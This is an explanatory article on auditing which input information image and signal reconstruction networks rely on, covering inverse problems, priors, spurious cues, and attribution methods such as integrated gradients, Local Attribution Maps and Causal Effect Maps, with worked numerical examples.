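# Auditing which input information a reconstruction model relies on

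## What does it mean for a reconstruction model to rely on its input?

A reconstruction model is a neural network that estimates an image, a signal or a text from data that determine it only indirectly or in part. Radiology departments use such models to produce full images from shortened scans, microscopists use them to sharpen blurred images, and neuroscientists use them to turn recordings of brain activity into pictures of what a person was looking at. The output normally looks complete and does not show which parts the data determined and which parts the network filled in from its training. Auditing such a model means finding out what information in the input its output depends on, and whether that information is evidence about the thing being reconstructed.

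### Many targets fit the same data

Reconstruction is what mathematicians call an inverse problem. An unknown target z (the sharp image, say) passes through a measurement process A and picks up noise, and the result is the data x:

x = A(z) + noise

The measurement A maps the target z to the data x, and the model has to recover z from x. *Deep Learning Techniques for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (Ongie, Jalal and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, describes two obstacles. A may take fewer independent measurements than the target has unknowns, in which case infinitely many targets produce exactly the same data. Or A may shrink some differences between targets so much that a little noise hides them. As a simple example of the first obstacle, suppose we know only that two numbers add up to 10. The pair could be 5 and 5, or 2 and 8, and arithmetic alone can't determine which, though knowing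 where the numbers came from might.

So something other than the data has to choose. Classical methods look for the z that minimises a sum of two terms:

½‖A(z) − x‖² + r(z)

The first term grows as the measurement that z would have produced differs more from the actual data. The second, the regulariser, grows when z looks unlikely, for instance because it is not smooth. If the noise is Gaussian and r is proportional to the negative logarithm of a prior probability, the minimiser is the most probable target given the data.

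Deep learning has mostly changed where r comes from. In *Roadmap on Deep Learning for Microscopy*, Volpe, Wählby and colleagues (2023) contrast the older hand-picked priors with ones that networks learn from large datasets. Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Solvers built on these models still combine the same two ingredients, according to *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026). They usually sample from the range of plausible targets instead of searching for a single minimum.

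Different objects can fit the same measured data. *Mining the manifolds of deep generative models for multiple data-consistent solutions* (2022) points out that in tomography there is in general no guarantee that the object a method returns is the most accurate, or the most useful, of those that fit. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove that hallucinations (plausible output content that is false and that the input did not determine) can arise from the inverse problem itself, whatever network is used to solve it. A separate area of mathematics deals with which components of a target a given measurement can determine.

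### Three examples and a common pipeline

In super-resolution, the measurement blurs an image and then keeps only some of its pixels. Shrinking the image fourfold along each side leaves one pixel for every sixteen in the original.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), by contrast, loses information when scans are shortened. The scanner records spatial frequencies line by line, at a rate limited by its hardware, so the main way to shorten a scan is to record fewer lines. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider et al., 2021) describes a competition in which eight groups reconstructed brain scans from about a quarter or an eighth of the full data. The organisers held back the complete scans as the reference.

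The third example is the reconstruction of seen images from brain activity. Here A covers everything between the picture on the screen and the numbers from the brain scanner, and nobody can write it down. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, divide the usual pipeline into three components:

- The translator converts the brain recording into latent features, often by plain linear regression.
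- The latent features are a list of numbers that stands in for the image. Early work used local contrasts, and recent work uses features from CLIP, a network that links images with text.
- The generator turns the latent features into a picture. In recent systems it is a text-to-image diffusion model.

Shirakawa and colleagues note that networks that go straight from brain activity to image can be thought of as containing these components implicitly. The division is also a useful rough description of other reconstruction models, and it shows where outside knowledge enters. A generator trained on photographs tends to produce something photograph-like even from poor latent features, so the pipeline can return realistic but inaccurate pictures. The translator is another source of outside knowledge, since it has only learned to produce features like those in its training set.

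MRI networks have a safeguard that the brain pipeline lacks. The leading fastMRI entries combined learned image processing with a data-fidelity term, a step that pulls the candidate image back towards the recorded frequencies. This step requires a known A. Ongie and colleagues point out that when A is unknown, all information about it has to come from the training data. Training on pairs of inputs and targets does not distinguish input content that the target produced from content that merely accompanied it.

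### What an output can rest on

Four terms are needed to keep the possibilities apart.

A model's *prior* is its expectation about outputs before any input arrives, whether learned from training data or built in by the designer. Rodgers (1990) argues in *Characterization and Error Analysis of Profiles Retrieved From Remote Sounding Measurements*, a paper on measuring the atmosphere from a distance, that every method for an ill-posed problem has a prior, even if its designers never wrote one down, because something must supply the content that the measurement does not determine. He also explains how to find the prior by looking for an output that the whole chain of measurement and reconstruction returns unchanged.

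*Genuine information* is input content that depends on the target through the measurement. For example, the recorded frequencies of an MRI scan depend on the tissue in the scanner, and this will also hold for the next patient.

A *spurious cue* is a feature of the input that was correlated with the target in the training data, although the measurement process does not make it depend on the target. For example, if a hospital scanned most of its tumour patients on one machine, and that machine leaves a faint noise pattern, a network could learn to draw tumour-like tissue whenever the pattern appears.

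Clean published cases in image reconstruction are hard to find. The nearest is probably in *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022), which examines MRI. Raw scanner data are scarce, so researchers often download finished images and compute artificial "raw" data from them. But scanner software has commonly enlarged those images by padding the frequency data with zeros at the edges, which squeezes the real data into the centre, where the usual sampling patterns are densest. A nominal sample of 17% then covers 24% or 38% of the real data, depending on the pattern. With the common twofold padding, the measured error of three standard algorithms fell by 26 to 42%. Part of this improvement arises because the algorithms receive more real data than the nominal sampling rate indicates. The effect of JPEG compression is closer to a cue, because the algorithms benefit from regularities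 that compression leaves in the training images and the data computed from them, and raw scans lack these regularities.

Finally, *misused information* is real input content that the model uses in a way that makes the output worse or unsupported. The data from one fastMRI case contained a strong susceptibility effect, a local distortion of the magnetic field. Two of the three finalist methods exaggerated this effect and added false blood vessels beside it.

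An accurate-looking output can come from any of these. If the test cases come from the same source as the training cases, a good prior will produce the right output for most of them, a spurious cue will still hold, and a misuse that spoils a few dozen pixels will hardly change an average over the whole image. Muckley and colleagues report that images in which radiologists found hallucinated structures had high scores on the structural similarity index, the competition's measure of agreement with the reference. Iagaru and colleagues quote a clinical study of a commercial method for faster MRI in which image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences showed new artefacts. In the JPEG experiments of Shimron and colleagues, the reference image had undergone the same compression as the training data, so the error score could not reflect the effects of compression.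 In one example, the error dropped by 30% although the reconstructions looked alike.

Testing a model on unfamiliar data reveals more about what it relies on. Networks trained on zero-padded images did up to 47% worse on unpadded ones. In the fastMRI competition, models trained on data from Siemens scanners did poorly on data from General Electric machines, which store their frequencies in a slightly different format. A drop like this shows that something in the model was specific to the familiar data, but the score alone doesn't show whether it was the prior, a cue, or a processing step designed for a certain file format.

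### A one-number example

The balance between prior and data is easiest to see when the target is a single number, z. Suppose such values average 100, with a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10), and an instrument that measures z directly reads 120. How far should the estimate move from 100 towards 120?

The cost function in Line, Wolf and colleagues (2013), in *A Systematic Retrieval Analysis of Secondary Eclipse Spectra I*, a comparison of methods for inferring the atmospheres of distant planets, covers this case. It adds the squared misfit to the data, divided by the noise variance v, to the squared distance from the prior mean, divided by the prior variance:

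(120 − z)² / v + (z − 100)² / 100

Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives

estimate = 100 + k(120 − 100), with k = 100 / (100 + v)

The factor k is the share of the surprise that the estimate accepts. A precise instrument and a poor one give these results:

| Noise variance v | k | Estimate | Remaining standard deviation | Estimate if the prior mean were 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
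| 11.1 | 0.9 | 118 | 3.2 | 119 |
| 900 | 0.1 | 102 | 9.5 | 111 |

Both 118 and 102 are plausible values for something that averages 100 and varies by about 10, but only the 118 rests mainly on the data. The last column shows that moving the prior mean by 10 shifts the first estimate by 1 and the second by 9. Someone who saw only the two estimates could not tell which one depended more on the prior.

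Rodgers derived the version for many unknowns at once. Leaving error terms aside, the estimate is M × truth + (I − M) × prior, where I is the identity matrix and M, the averaging kernel, replaces k. Atmospheric scientists routinely report M. Its diagonal elements add up to the number of independent pieces of information that the data supplied. *Laboratory study of mineral dust optical properties* (2026) reports 8.07 for nine retrieved quantities; the data only weakly constrained one of them, a particle diameter. The official data from the carbon dioxide satellite OCO-2 include the averaging kernel for each retrieval (*WOMBAT*, 2021), so users can look up the altitudes at which the prior has more weight.

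Researchers in that field don't treat the use of a prior as a defect, and the example shows why. With a noise variance of 900, k = 0.1 is the correct weight. A model that applied k = 0.9 to the same poor instrument would also report 118 and would rely heavily on its input, but its error variance would be about 730, compared with 100 for a model that ignored the instrument and always answered 100. The model with k = 0.9 is the simplest case of misused information, because it treats noise as signal.

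A prior needs its own justification. Priors do not come from the physics of the measurement, as *Deep learning based dictionary learning and tomographic image reconstruction* (2021) observes, and their effect on the result grows with the noise. Even priors meant to be uninformative can bias the result. Line and colleagues found that when only a few brightness measurements of a planet were available, such priors alone pushed the inferred ratio of carbon to oxygen towards particular values. In medicine, the concern is that a prior suited to normal anatomy could overrule weak evidence of disease in an unusual patient. This is consistent with the fastMRI evaluation, in which radiologists saw abnormalities that models had reshaped into ordinary folds or vessels.

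### Three audit questions

In the example, k appears in the formula, but a trained network has no explicit k to read. Its effective k may vary across an image, and nothing ensures that this value is right for the noise. An auditor has to measure the network's reliance on its input experimentally, and different experiments test different things.

Suppose that the network in the example receives the instrument's serial number as a second input, and that one instrument happened to be used during training at sites where the true value was about 118. The network now outputs 118 for a new reading from that instrument.

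An auditor can test whether the model uses its input by replacing the whole input with unrelated data. If the output stays near 118, it comes from the model's prior. If it falls back to 100, the model was using the input, but the test can't distinguish whether it used the reading or the serial number.

Changing the reading and the serial number separately would show which of them the model uses. A method that assigns each input a share of the credit for the output would also show this, if it works as intended. Identifying which inputs the model uses is much harder for an image with a million pixels than for two inputs.

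No score computed from the network's response to this one input can show whether that part of the input bears on the target, because a serial number and a reading that each move the output by 18 get the same score. Finding out requires knowledge of how the instrument works, or cases in which the usual link between the serial number and the true value is broken, such as the same instrument at a site where the true value is 95.

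## How is an output traced back to parts of the input?

In the serial number example, the network returned 118, while its prior alone gives 100. An attribution method divides that difference of 18 between the two inputs, the reading and the serial number. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines the task for any network F that turns n input numbers into one output number. An attribution is a list of n scores, each giving one input's contribution to the output relative to a baseline input x′. The baseline represents absent information, and for photographs it is often a black image. A saliency map displays the scores over the input image.

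### Gradients and saturation

The simplest score is the gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when input i changes slightly. Software computes it for all inputs at once by applying the chain rule backwards through the network. For the estimate 100 + k(reading − 100), the gradient with respect to the reading is k, which is the weight the auditor wants to know.

*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, a 2026 paper on memorisation in diffusion models, contains the version for many pixels. Suppose that images follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and that the input x is such an image plus noise of variance σ². The best estimate of the clean image is

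m(x) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(x − μ)

The matrix Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹ contains all the gradients. Row i gives how much output pixel i changes per unit change in each input pixel. With a single pixel, the matrix equals k from the one-number example.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 100 and noise variance 100. If they vary independently, the estimate of the first pixel moves by 0.5 per unit of its own reading and does not depend on the neighbour's. If their covariance is 80, the weights on the two readings become 0.40 and 0.24. The measurement is the same in both cases, so the neighbour's weight of 0.24 comes entirely from prior knowledge that nearby pixels tend to be alike. A gradient measures how strongly the output responds to an input pixel, and that response depends partly on the prior.

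A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input value. In a linear model, this product is the amount the input adds to the output. A drawback for images is that a black pixel always scores zero, whatever its role, because its value is zero. Gu and Dong (2020), in *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps*, argue more generally that brightness should not affect the score, because edges and textures may stay the same when brightness changes.

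The gradient and the gradient times the input both miss an input's influence when the output has levelled off, which is called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 both scores are 0, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Saturation can occur in reconstruction when a network has already drawn an edge at full strength, because small changes to the pixels responsible for the edge then make little difference.

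Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiply the average by the distance covered:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For min(x, 1) with baseline 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1.

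That score equals the whole change in output, which is an instance of a general property called completeness:

Σ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. It also provides a practical check, because programs approximate the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the scores' total within 5% of the right value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise using more steps if the scores do not add up.

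The property fixes the total, but how it is divided depends on the path from baseline to input. Consider min(x₁, x₂) with both baselines at 0 and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Along the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients assigns it the full change of 1. Another method switches the inputs on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results, which gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

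They nevertheless argued that integrated gradients are the only path-based method that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions, each of which singles out the method within a class of attribution methods. These proofs make the method's assumptions explicit, but they don't show that its baseline is right for a particular network. With a black baseline, for instance, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so black parts of an image always score zero.

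The baseline also limits what the scores explain. Suppose the baseline is a reading of 100, and the reading of 120 moves an estimate from 100 to 118. The scores then add up to 18. The other 100 is the output at the baseline, which the map doesn't show.

### Choosing what to explain in an image

Each of these formulas applies to a single output number. A translation network produces several word pieces, so Sundararajan and colleagues computed a separate attribution for each one. The German "morgen", for example, traced back mostly to "morning". This is manageable for a sentence, but enlarging a 64 by 64 image fourfold in each dimension produces 65,536 output pixels, each with its own map of 4,096 scores.

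Most of those maps would also fail to distinguish a good network from a poor one. The brightness of an output pixel mainly follows the brightness of the input at the same place, so the map would show a spot there and little else. The Gaussian denoiser behaves the same way as the noise goes to zero. Its gradient matrix approaches the identity, so in the limit each output pixel copies the input pixel at the same place.

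One way to get a single number is to average the error over the whole image. *Evaluating the Use of Reconstruction Error for Novelty Localization* (Feeney and Hughes, 2021) does this for an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. Engineers use autoencoders to find defects or abnormal tissue, assuming that the badly rebuilt pixels are the unfamiliar ones. Feeney and Hughes trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and tested it on all ten digits. For each test image, they compared the ten pixels with the largest error to the ten pixels to which the average error was most sensitive. The two sets most often shared four pixels for familiar digits and two for unfamiliar ones. The images were 28 pixels wide, and the sensitive pixel farthest from any high-error pixel was on average more than 8 pixels from the nearest one.

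An error in one part of a reconstruction may therefore come from a different part of the input. The overlap that did occur is also hard to interpret, because an autoencoder's input is its own target. Changing an input pixel changes the error directly, even if the network's output stays the same. An average over the image is also of limited use to a radiologist who wants to know which parts of the input a particular vessel came from.

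### Local Attribution Maps

Gu and Dong designed Local Attribution Maps for super-resolution networks. The method keeps the idea of integrated gradients and changes the quantity explained, the baseline and the path:

1. Choose a small square patch of the output image. The map will show which input pixels influenced this patch.
2. Reduce the patch to one number with an edge detector D, which adds up the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. Brightening the whole patch evenly leaves D unchanged.
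3. Blur the low-resolution input I to obtain the baseline I′. Blurring removes edges and textures but keeps colour and overall brightness.
4. Sharpen the baseline gradually by narrowing the blur until the original input returns.
5. At each step, compute the gradient of D with respect to every input pixel and multiply it by the change in that pixel's value up to the next step. The sum of these products over all steps is the pixel's score.

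In symbols, if γ(α) is the input blurred with width (1 − α)σ, the score of pixel i is

LAMᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂D(F(γ(α)))/∂γᵢ(α) × ∂γᵢ(α)/∂α dα

Gu and Dong found 100 steps sufficient. Completeness still holds, so the scores add up to D(F(I)) − D(F(I′)), the edge strength that the network gains when the blur disappears. (The paper's formula for the discrete sum subtracts neighbouring steps in the opposite order, which reverses every sign. The published maps show absolute values, so they look the same either way.)

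Progressive sharpening avoids a form of saturation. When an image fades in from black, even the dim versions contain all the edges, and the gradients along that path carry little information. This straight-line path also gives every step the same weight. Gu and Dong observed that, with progressive sharpening, the largest changes along the path occurred where the detector's output rose steeply.

The design also has drawbacks. A pixel in the middle of a large flat area keeps its value when the image is blurred, so it scores zero even if its flatness helped the network leave out texture. D also measures how much edge the patch contains without comparing the patch with the true image. If a network draws stripes in the wrong direction, the map will highlight the pixels that led to them, just as it would for correct stripes.

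### Do networks that use more pixels perform better?

To compare networks, Gu and Dong needed images on which the networks' results differ. They cut more than 30,000 squares of 256 by 256 pixels from two standard photograph collections and used several networks to enlarge low-resolution versions. They then looked for squares with poor average results and large differences between networks. After removing duplicates and unidentifiable content by hand, they had 150 images, and they analysed the central 16 by 16 patch of each. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a logarithmic measure of accuracy in decibels, where higher is better) was 20.87 dB on this set, compared with 28.59 and 24.12 dB on the two source collections.

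They summarised each map with a diffusion index, which has nothing to do with diffusion models. It starts from the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. With gᵢ as the absolute score of pixel i, ḡ as the mean score and n as the number of pixels,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |gᵢ − gⱼ| / (2n²ḡ)

DI = (1 − G) × 100

If all pixels have the same score, G is 0 and the index is 100. When only a fraction of the pixels share the attribution equally and the rest score zero, the index is that fraction as a percentage. For example, if a quarter of the pixels share it, G is 0.75 and the index is 25. The index does not depend on position, so shuffling the pixels of a map would leave it unchanged. A high value therefore means that many pixels contribute, but not necessarily distant ones.

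The receptive field is the region of the input that the network's architecture allows to affect a given output pixel.

| Network | Receptive field | Diffusion index | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSRCNN | 17 × 17 | 0.8 | 20.30 |
| CARN | 45 × 45 | 1.8 | 21.27 |
| EDSR | 75 × 75 | 3.0 | 20.96 |
| RRDBNet | 703 × 703 | 13.4 | 20.96 |
| RNAN | whole image | 13.2 | 21.91 |
| RCAN | whole image | 16.6 | 22.20 |
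| SAN | whole image | 18.6 | 22.55 |

Across 48 networks, the logarithm of the diffusion index had a correlation above 0.8 with the accuracy of the output, whether measured by PSNR or by LPIPS, which is designed to match human judgements of similarity. Gu and Dong concluded that networks generally do better when they draw on more pixels, and that most modern networks have a larger receptive field than they use.

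The correlation is strong, but it doesn't establish that the extra pixels caused the improvement. Thirty of the 48 networks were versions of two designs, FSRCNN and EDSR, in different sizes. Bigger FSRCNN networks used more pixels and were more accurate, but their size could have improved accuracy in other ways. Some individual comparisons also don't fit the trend. RRDBNet has more than four times the diffusion index of EDSR but the same PSNR, and CARN has a higher PSNR than both with an index of 1.8.

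The area a network uses also depends on the image's content. Networks used wide areas for regular stripes and grids, such as the windows of a skyscraper, but the maps often stayed narrow for people and animals. In one example, SAN and another network, DRLN, used a wide area and still produced the wrong texture. Gu and Dong noted these failures, but their maps could not show which of the highlighted pixels had caused them.

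### Replacing patches to separate help from harm

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Low-level Vision Models with Causal Effect Maps*, approached the question by changing the input and measuring whether the output got better or worse. They divided a 256 by 256 image into 1,024 patches of 8 by 8 pixels and chose a region of interest in the output. They then replaced one patch outside that region with a random patch from a library of photographs, ran the network, and recorded the PSNR of the region. The effect of a patch is

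effect = PSNR with the original patch − average PSNR with replacement patches

The effect is positive if the original patch helped the network reconstruct the region, and negative if an average patch from another photograph would have worked better. In the terms used here, a patch with a negative effect contains misused information.

The replacement has to be realistic but different from the original. A black square is unlike anything in the training data and could disrupt the network for that reason alone, while blurring a patch of clear sky barely changes it. Hu and colleagues therefore used real image content and gave each replacement the same downsampling, noise or rain as the original.

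Averaging over 500 replacements per patch takes 512,000 runs of the network for a single map, or about ten hours for a large model on one graphics processor. A shortcut tries three replacements per patch and drops the patch if none of them changes the PSNR by 0.01 dB or more. Only the remaining patches get 50 further replacements. The shortcut needed 4.9% of the runs, and its maps scored 82.6% on the paper's measure of similarity to the full maps.

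Hu and colleagues used the 150 test images from the earlier study and added two further tasks: denoising, which removes random noise, and deraining, which removes artificial rain streaks. They tested four network designs on all three tasks. Each cell gives the average percentage of patches that helped, followed by the percentage that harmed:

| Network | Super-resolution | Denoising | Deraining |
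|---|---|---|---|
| X-Restormer | 38.3 / 27.9 | 7.9 / 4.2 | 29.6 / 22.4 |
| RCAN | 31.1 / 21.4 | 4.8 / 0.6 | 3.6 / 9.1 |
| SwinIR | 22.9 / 18.8 | 4.9 / 1.8 | 8.9 / 2.7 |
| SRResNet | 7.0 / 3.0 | 3.7 / 0.3 | 1.4 / 3.8 |

Super-resolution networks that use more of the image have more helpful patches, but also many more harmful ones. For SRCNN, an early network with a tiny receptive field, about 3% of patches had any effect, and only one in 27 of those was harmful. For RCAN, about half of all patches had an effect, and 41% of those were harmful. For DRLN, harmful patches outnumbered helpful ones, 27.8% to 23.5%. Harmful patches usually had a smaller effect than helpful ones. Averaged over the test set, the worst patch for RCAN lowered reconstruction quality by 0.31 dB, and the best raised it by 1.17 dB.

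The harm can be much greater in individual images. In one example, the most harmful patch lowered PSNR by 4.98 dB for SAN and 3.43 dB for RCAN, but no patch lowered it by more than 0.31 dB for SwinIR. Hu and colleagues then used an optimiser to adjust a single pixel in RCAN's most harmful patch to bring the output closer to the true image. The PSNR rose by 5.13 dB, and the wrong texture became correct. This shows that one pixel outside the region can determine which texture RCAN produces inside it, but not what any natural value of that pixel would have done, because the optimiser had access to the true image.

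They traced the problem to RCAN's global pooling, a step that averages each internal feature map over the whole image and uses the result to adjust the processing everywhere. Replacing it with averages over smaller areas considerably reduced the largest harmful effect.

In denoising, by contrast, between 88% and 97% of patches had no effect in every network tested, including networks whose receptive field covered the whole image. Hu and colleagues infer that mechanisms for gathering distant information may be futile in this task. That is plausible for image content, since random noise at one pixel gives no information about noise at another. But the replacement patches had the same kind of noise as the originals, so replacing them would hardly change the output of a network that estimated the noise level from the entire image. The map would not show this use of distant pixels.

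Deraining fell in between, and designs differed widely. In deraining, RCAN used far less of the image than in super-resolution, and more of what it used was harmful than helpful. When Hu and colleagues trained networks on all three tasks together, the networks used distant patches far less in super-resolution, even in designs that can draw on the whole image, and accuracy on that task fell the most. Their behaviour in denoising and deraining barely changed. How widely a network draws on its input therefore depends on its training and task as well as its architecture.

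This evidence weakens, but does not overturn, the claim that using a wider area of the input is better. Super-resolution networks that use a wider area still tend to produce better results, though that area includes harmful patches as well as helpful ones. Denoising networks work with a narrow area, so an auditor can't judge a network's quality by how much of the input its map covers.

The two methods differ mainly in the quantity they explain. Gu and Dong measure the strength of edges in the output, while Hu and colleagues measure the output's accuracy. Hu and colleagues describe the difference as correlation versus causation, but that seems too strong. Gu and Dong's Local Attribution Maps are built from the network's own gradients, which measure how its output responds to changes in the input, and the two kinds of map often have similar shapes.

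Measuring accuracy requires the true image, so an auditor can draw a Causal Effect Map on test data but not for a new patient whose true anatomy is unknown. Replacing one patch at a time also underestimates how much the model relies on duplicated information. If two patches show the same window pattern and either would be enough, replacing one changes little. The maps can also depend on where the replacement patches come from. Two photograph libraries gave almost identical results, but in one example, patches from elsewhere in the same image produced completely different maps.

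### Recent work on diffusion and restoration models

To apply integrated gradients to a diffusion model's finished picture, an auditor has to hold the random starting noise fixed so the same input always gives the same output. Most recent work is on a single denoising step, where the gradients form a matrix with one row per output pixel and one column per input pixel.

For the best possible denoiser, this matrix equals the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one, divided by the noise variance. In the one-number example with a precise instrument, the remaining variance was 10 and the noise variance 11.1, which gives 0.9, the value of k. *JaRS*, a 2026 paper on finding memorised regions in generated images, adds up each row. The sum measures how much one output pixel changes when all input pixels shift by the same amount. The covariance formula suggests why this might reveal memorisation,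 because if a pixel's value is certain whatever the noise, its row contains only zeros. A row sum can also be small because large positive and negative entries cancel, so it contains less information than the full row.

Methods with the completeness property can also mislead readers about detail that comes from the prior, such as the lost fine detail discussed in *Bridging Restoration and Generation in One-step Diffusion for Real-World Image Super-Resolution* (2026). Integrated gradients, for example, must still distribute the full change in output over the input pixels. If a blurred smudge prompts the model to draw an eyelash, the smudge receives the score for the eyelash. The map correctly shows what triggered the detail, but a reader may wrongly conclude that the smudge contained it.

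Some researchers trace the input's influence through the network's internal components. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) does this for a type of autoencoder that encodes each image as a probability distribution. The procedure changes one property of the input and records the total change in the output. It then runs the original input, but gives one internal component the activations it had for the changed input. The part of the total change that reappears is the part that passes through this component. In principle, the same procedure could measure how much of a distant patch's harmful effect on RCAN passes through the global pooling step, without altering the network's design.

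Researchers still disagree about what a good map should look like. *HIMOSA* (2025) cites a higher diffusion index than earlier methods as evidence that its super-resolution network for remote-sensing images uses meaningful context. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) favours the opposite pattern. It computes the gradients of the central output pixel and averages them over 10,000 small photographs. Ordinary training spread the sensitivity over most of the image, which the paper associates with unrealistic artefacts. Training with masking produced stronger responses to specific pixels, which the paper considers an improvement. The map alone doesn't justify either reading, because helpful or harmful pixels can produce the same breadth.

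## Why can concentrated saliency have a good or a bad cause?

In a concentrated saliency map, a small part of the input carries most of the attribution. The model may have found the few measurements that matter, or it may have learned to read an accidental mark. The map alone cannot show which, because whether the highlighted input is evidence about the target depends on how the data were produced. Software computes the scores from the model, the input and, in many methods, a baseline, none of which contains a record of that history.

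### Three models with the same map

To prove this, suppose a model with ten inputs returns the first and ignores the other nine, so F(x) = x₁.

In case A, x₁ is a precise measurement of the target. In case B, x₁ is a sample number. It matched the target in the training data because a technician had numbered the samples by their known values. Nobody knows the value of a new sample in advance, so its number is arbitrary.

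Suppose that in both cases x₁ is 120, the other inputs are 100, and the baseline is 100 for every input. The gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for the rest. Integrated gradients give x₁ a score of 20 and the rest 0. The function, the input and the baseline are the same in A and B, so any method that uses only these three, however sophisticated, must return the same scores for both.

In case C, the model returns 100 + 0.001x₁, so its output barely depends on the data. Raising x₁ from 100 to 120 moves the output from 100.10 to 100.12, so integrated gradients give x₁ a score of 0.02 and every other input a score of 0. Plotting software commonly divides a map by its largest score before colouring it. After that step, all three maps consist of a single 1 and nine 0s.

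The Gini coefficient, which underlies Gu and Dong's diffusion index, does not separate the cases either. If x₁ has the score s and the others have 0, then 18 of the 100 ordered pairs of inputs differ by s and the other 82 pairs do not differ at all. The mean score is s/10. Therefore

G = 18s / (2 × 10² × s/10) = 18/20 = 0.9

The score s cancels, so G is 0.9 in all three cases, which is the highest possible value for ten inputs. Ten equal scores would give 0.

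Case C is easy to detect from the unscaled scores because, by completeness, they add up to the change in the output, which is 20 in cases A and B and 0.02 in case C. An auditor should therefore report this total next to the map. A small total isn't always a fault, though. A slope of 0.001 would be about right if the target had a standard deviation of 10 and the instrument's noise had a standard deviation of 316.

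The auditor cannot tell cases A and B apart even with the training data, because x₁ equalled the target throughout training in both cases and the two datasets could agree in every number. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) makes a similar point about brain recordings. Two brain processes may occur together because the brain works that way, or because the experimenter always presented two stimuli together, and data analysis cannot separate the two explanations. The auditor needs to know how the data were collected, or needs new data in which the accidental link no longer holds.

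*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, attribution methods that are both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing about how a model behaves, including whether it uses a spurious feature. A method is linear if its attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients is both complete and linear, as is SHAP, which averages an input's effect over the different orders in which inputs could be switched on. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to test it. Repeated runs would quickly distinguish case C from case A, but they could never distinguish B from A, because those two models return the same output for every possible input.

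### Local and redundant information

Concentrated saliency is harmless when the relevant information is in one place. For example, if a model is denoising an image whose pixels vary independently, a wide saliency map would be suspicious.

Concentrated saliency can also be harmless when the input contains the same information twice. Suppose a file format stores the same reading as both x₁ and x₂. A model can return x₁, x₂ or their average, and its outputs on real files will be identical. The Gini coefficient of its saliency is 0.9 if it returns x₁ or x₂ and 0.8 if it returns the average.

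When two inputs are correlated and equally useful, which one a model favours can depend on the learning algorithm and on chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) analyse this case in *The Attribution Impossibility*, using ρ for the correlation. They derive that gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, gives the favoured input 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, or about 5 times as much when ρ = 0.9. The lasso, a linear method that penalises large weights, can give one input all the attribution. Random forests, which average separately grown trees, divide attribution more evenly as the number of trees increases.

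Retraining with another random seed can reverse the order of two such inputs up to half the time. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. A computer has checked their proofs, but this only guarantees that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Their formulas describe trees and linear models, and they say that in neural networks the imbalance depends on the starting weights. Retraining still seems to be a sound test for reconstruction models. If the bright spot moves from one input to another without changing accuracy, the two inputs are probably interchangeable. If it doesn't move, the test is inconclusive, because an algorithm may always prefer the same copy.

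Two instruments that measure the same thing are not exact copies, however. If the target has a variance of 100 and each instrument adds independent noise with a variance of 100, the best estimate from one instrument has an error variance of 50, and the best estimate from both has an error variance of about 33. A model that uses only one of these instruments produces the same saliency map as a model that uses one of two exact copies, but it ignores data that could reduce its error.

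### Accidental cues and unused data

Case B involves a leak, because someone who already knew the answers had written them into the input. Cues also arise without anyone knowing the answer in advance. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined networks that diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and networks that had looked accurate failed in new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues blame the way researchers had gathered the training images, which created almost ideal conditions for learning shortcuts.

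These networks only output a diagnosis, whereas a reconstruction model produces a whole image, and a small marker could hardly contain enough information to determine all of it. The marker can still determine one uncertain detail, such as whether the image shows a lesion, while the remaining data determine the rest. An attribution for the lesion would then be concentrated on the marker.

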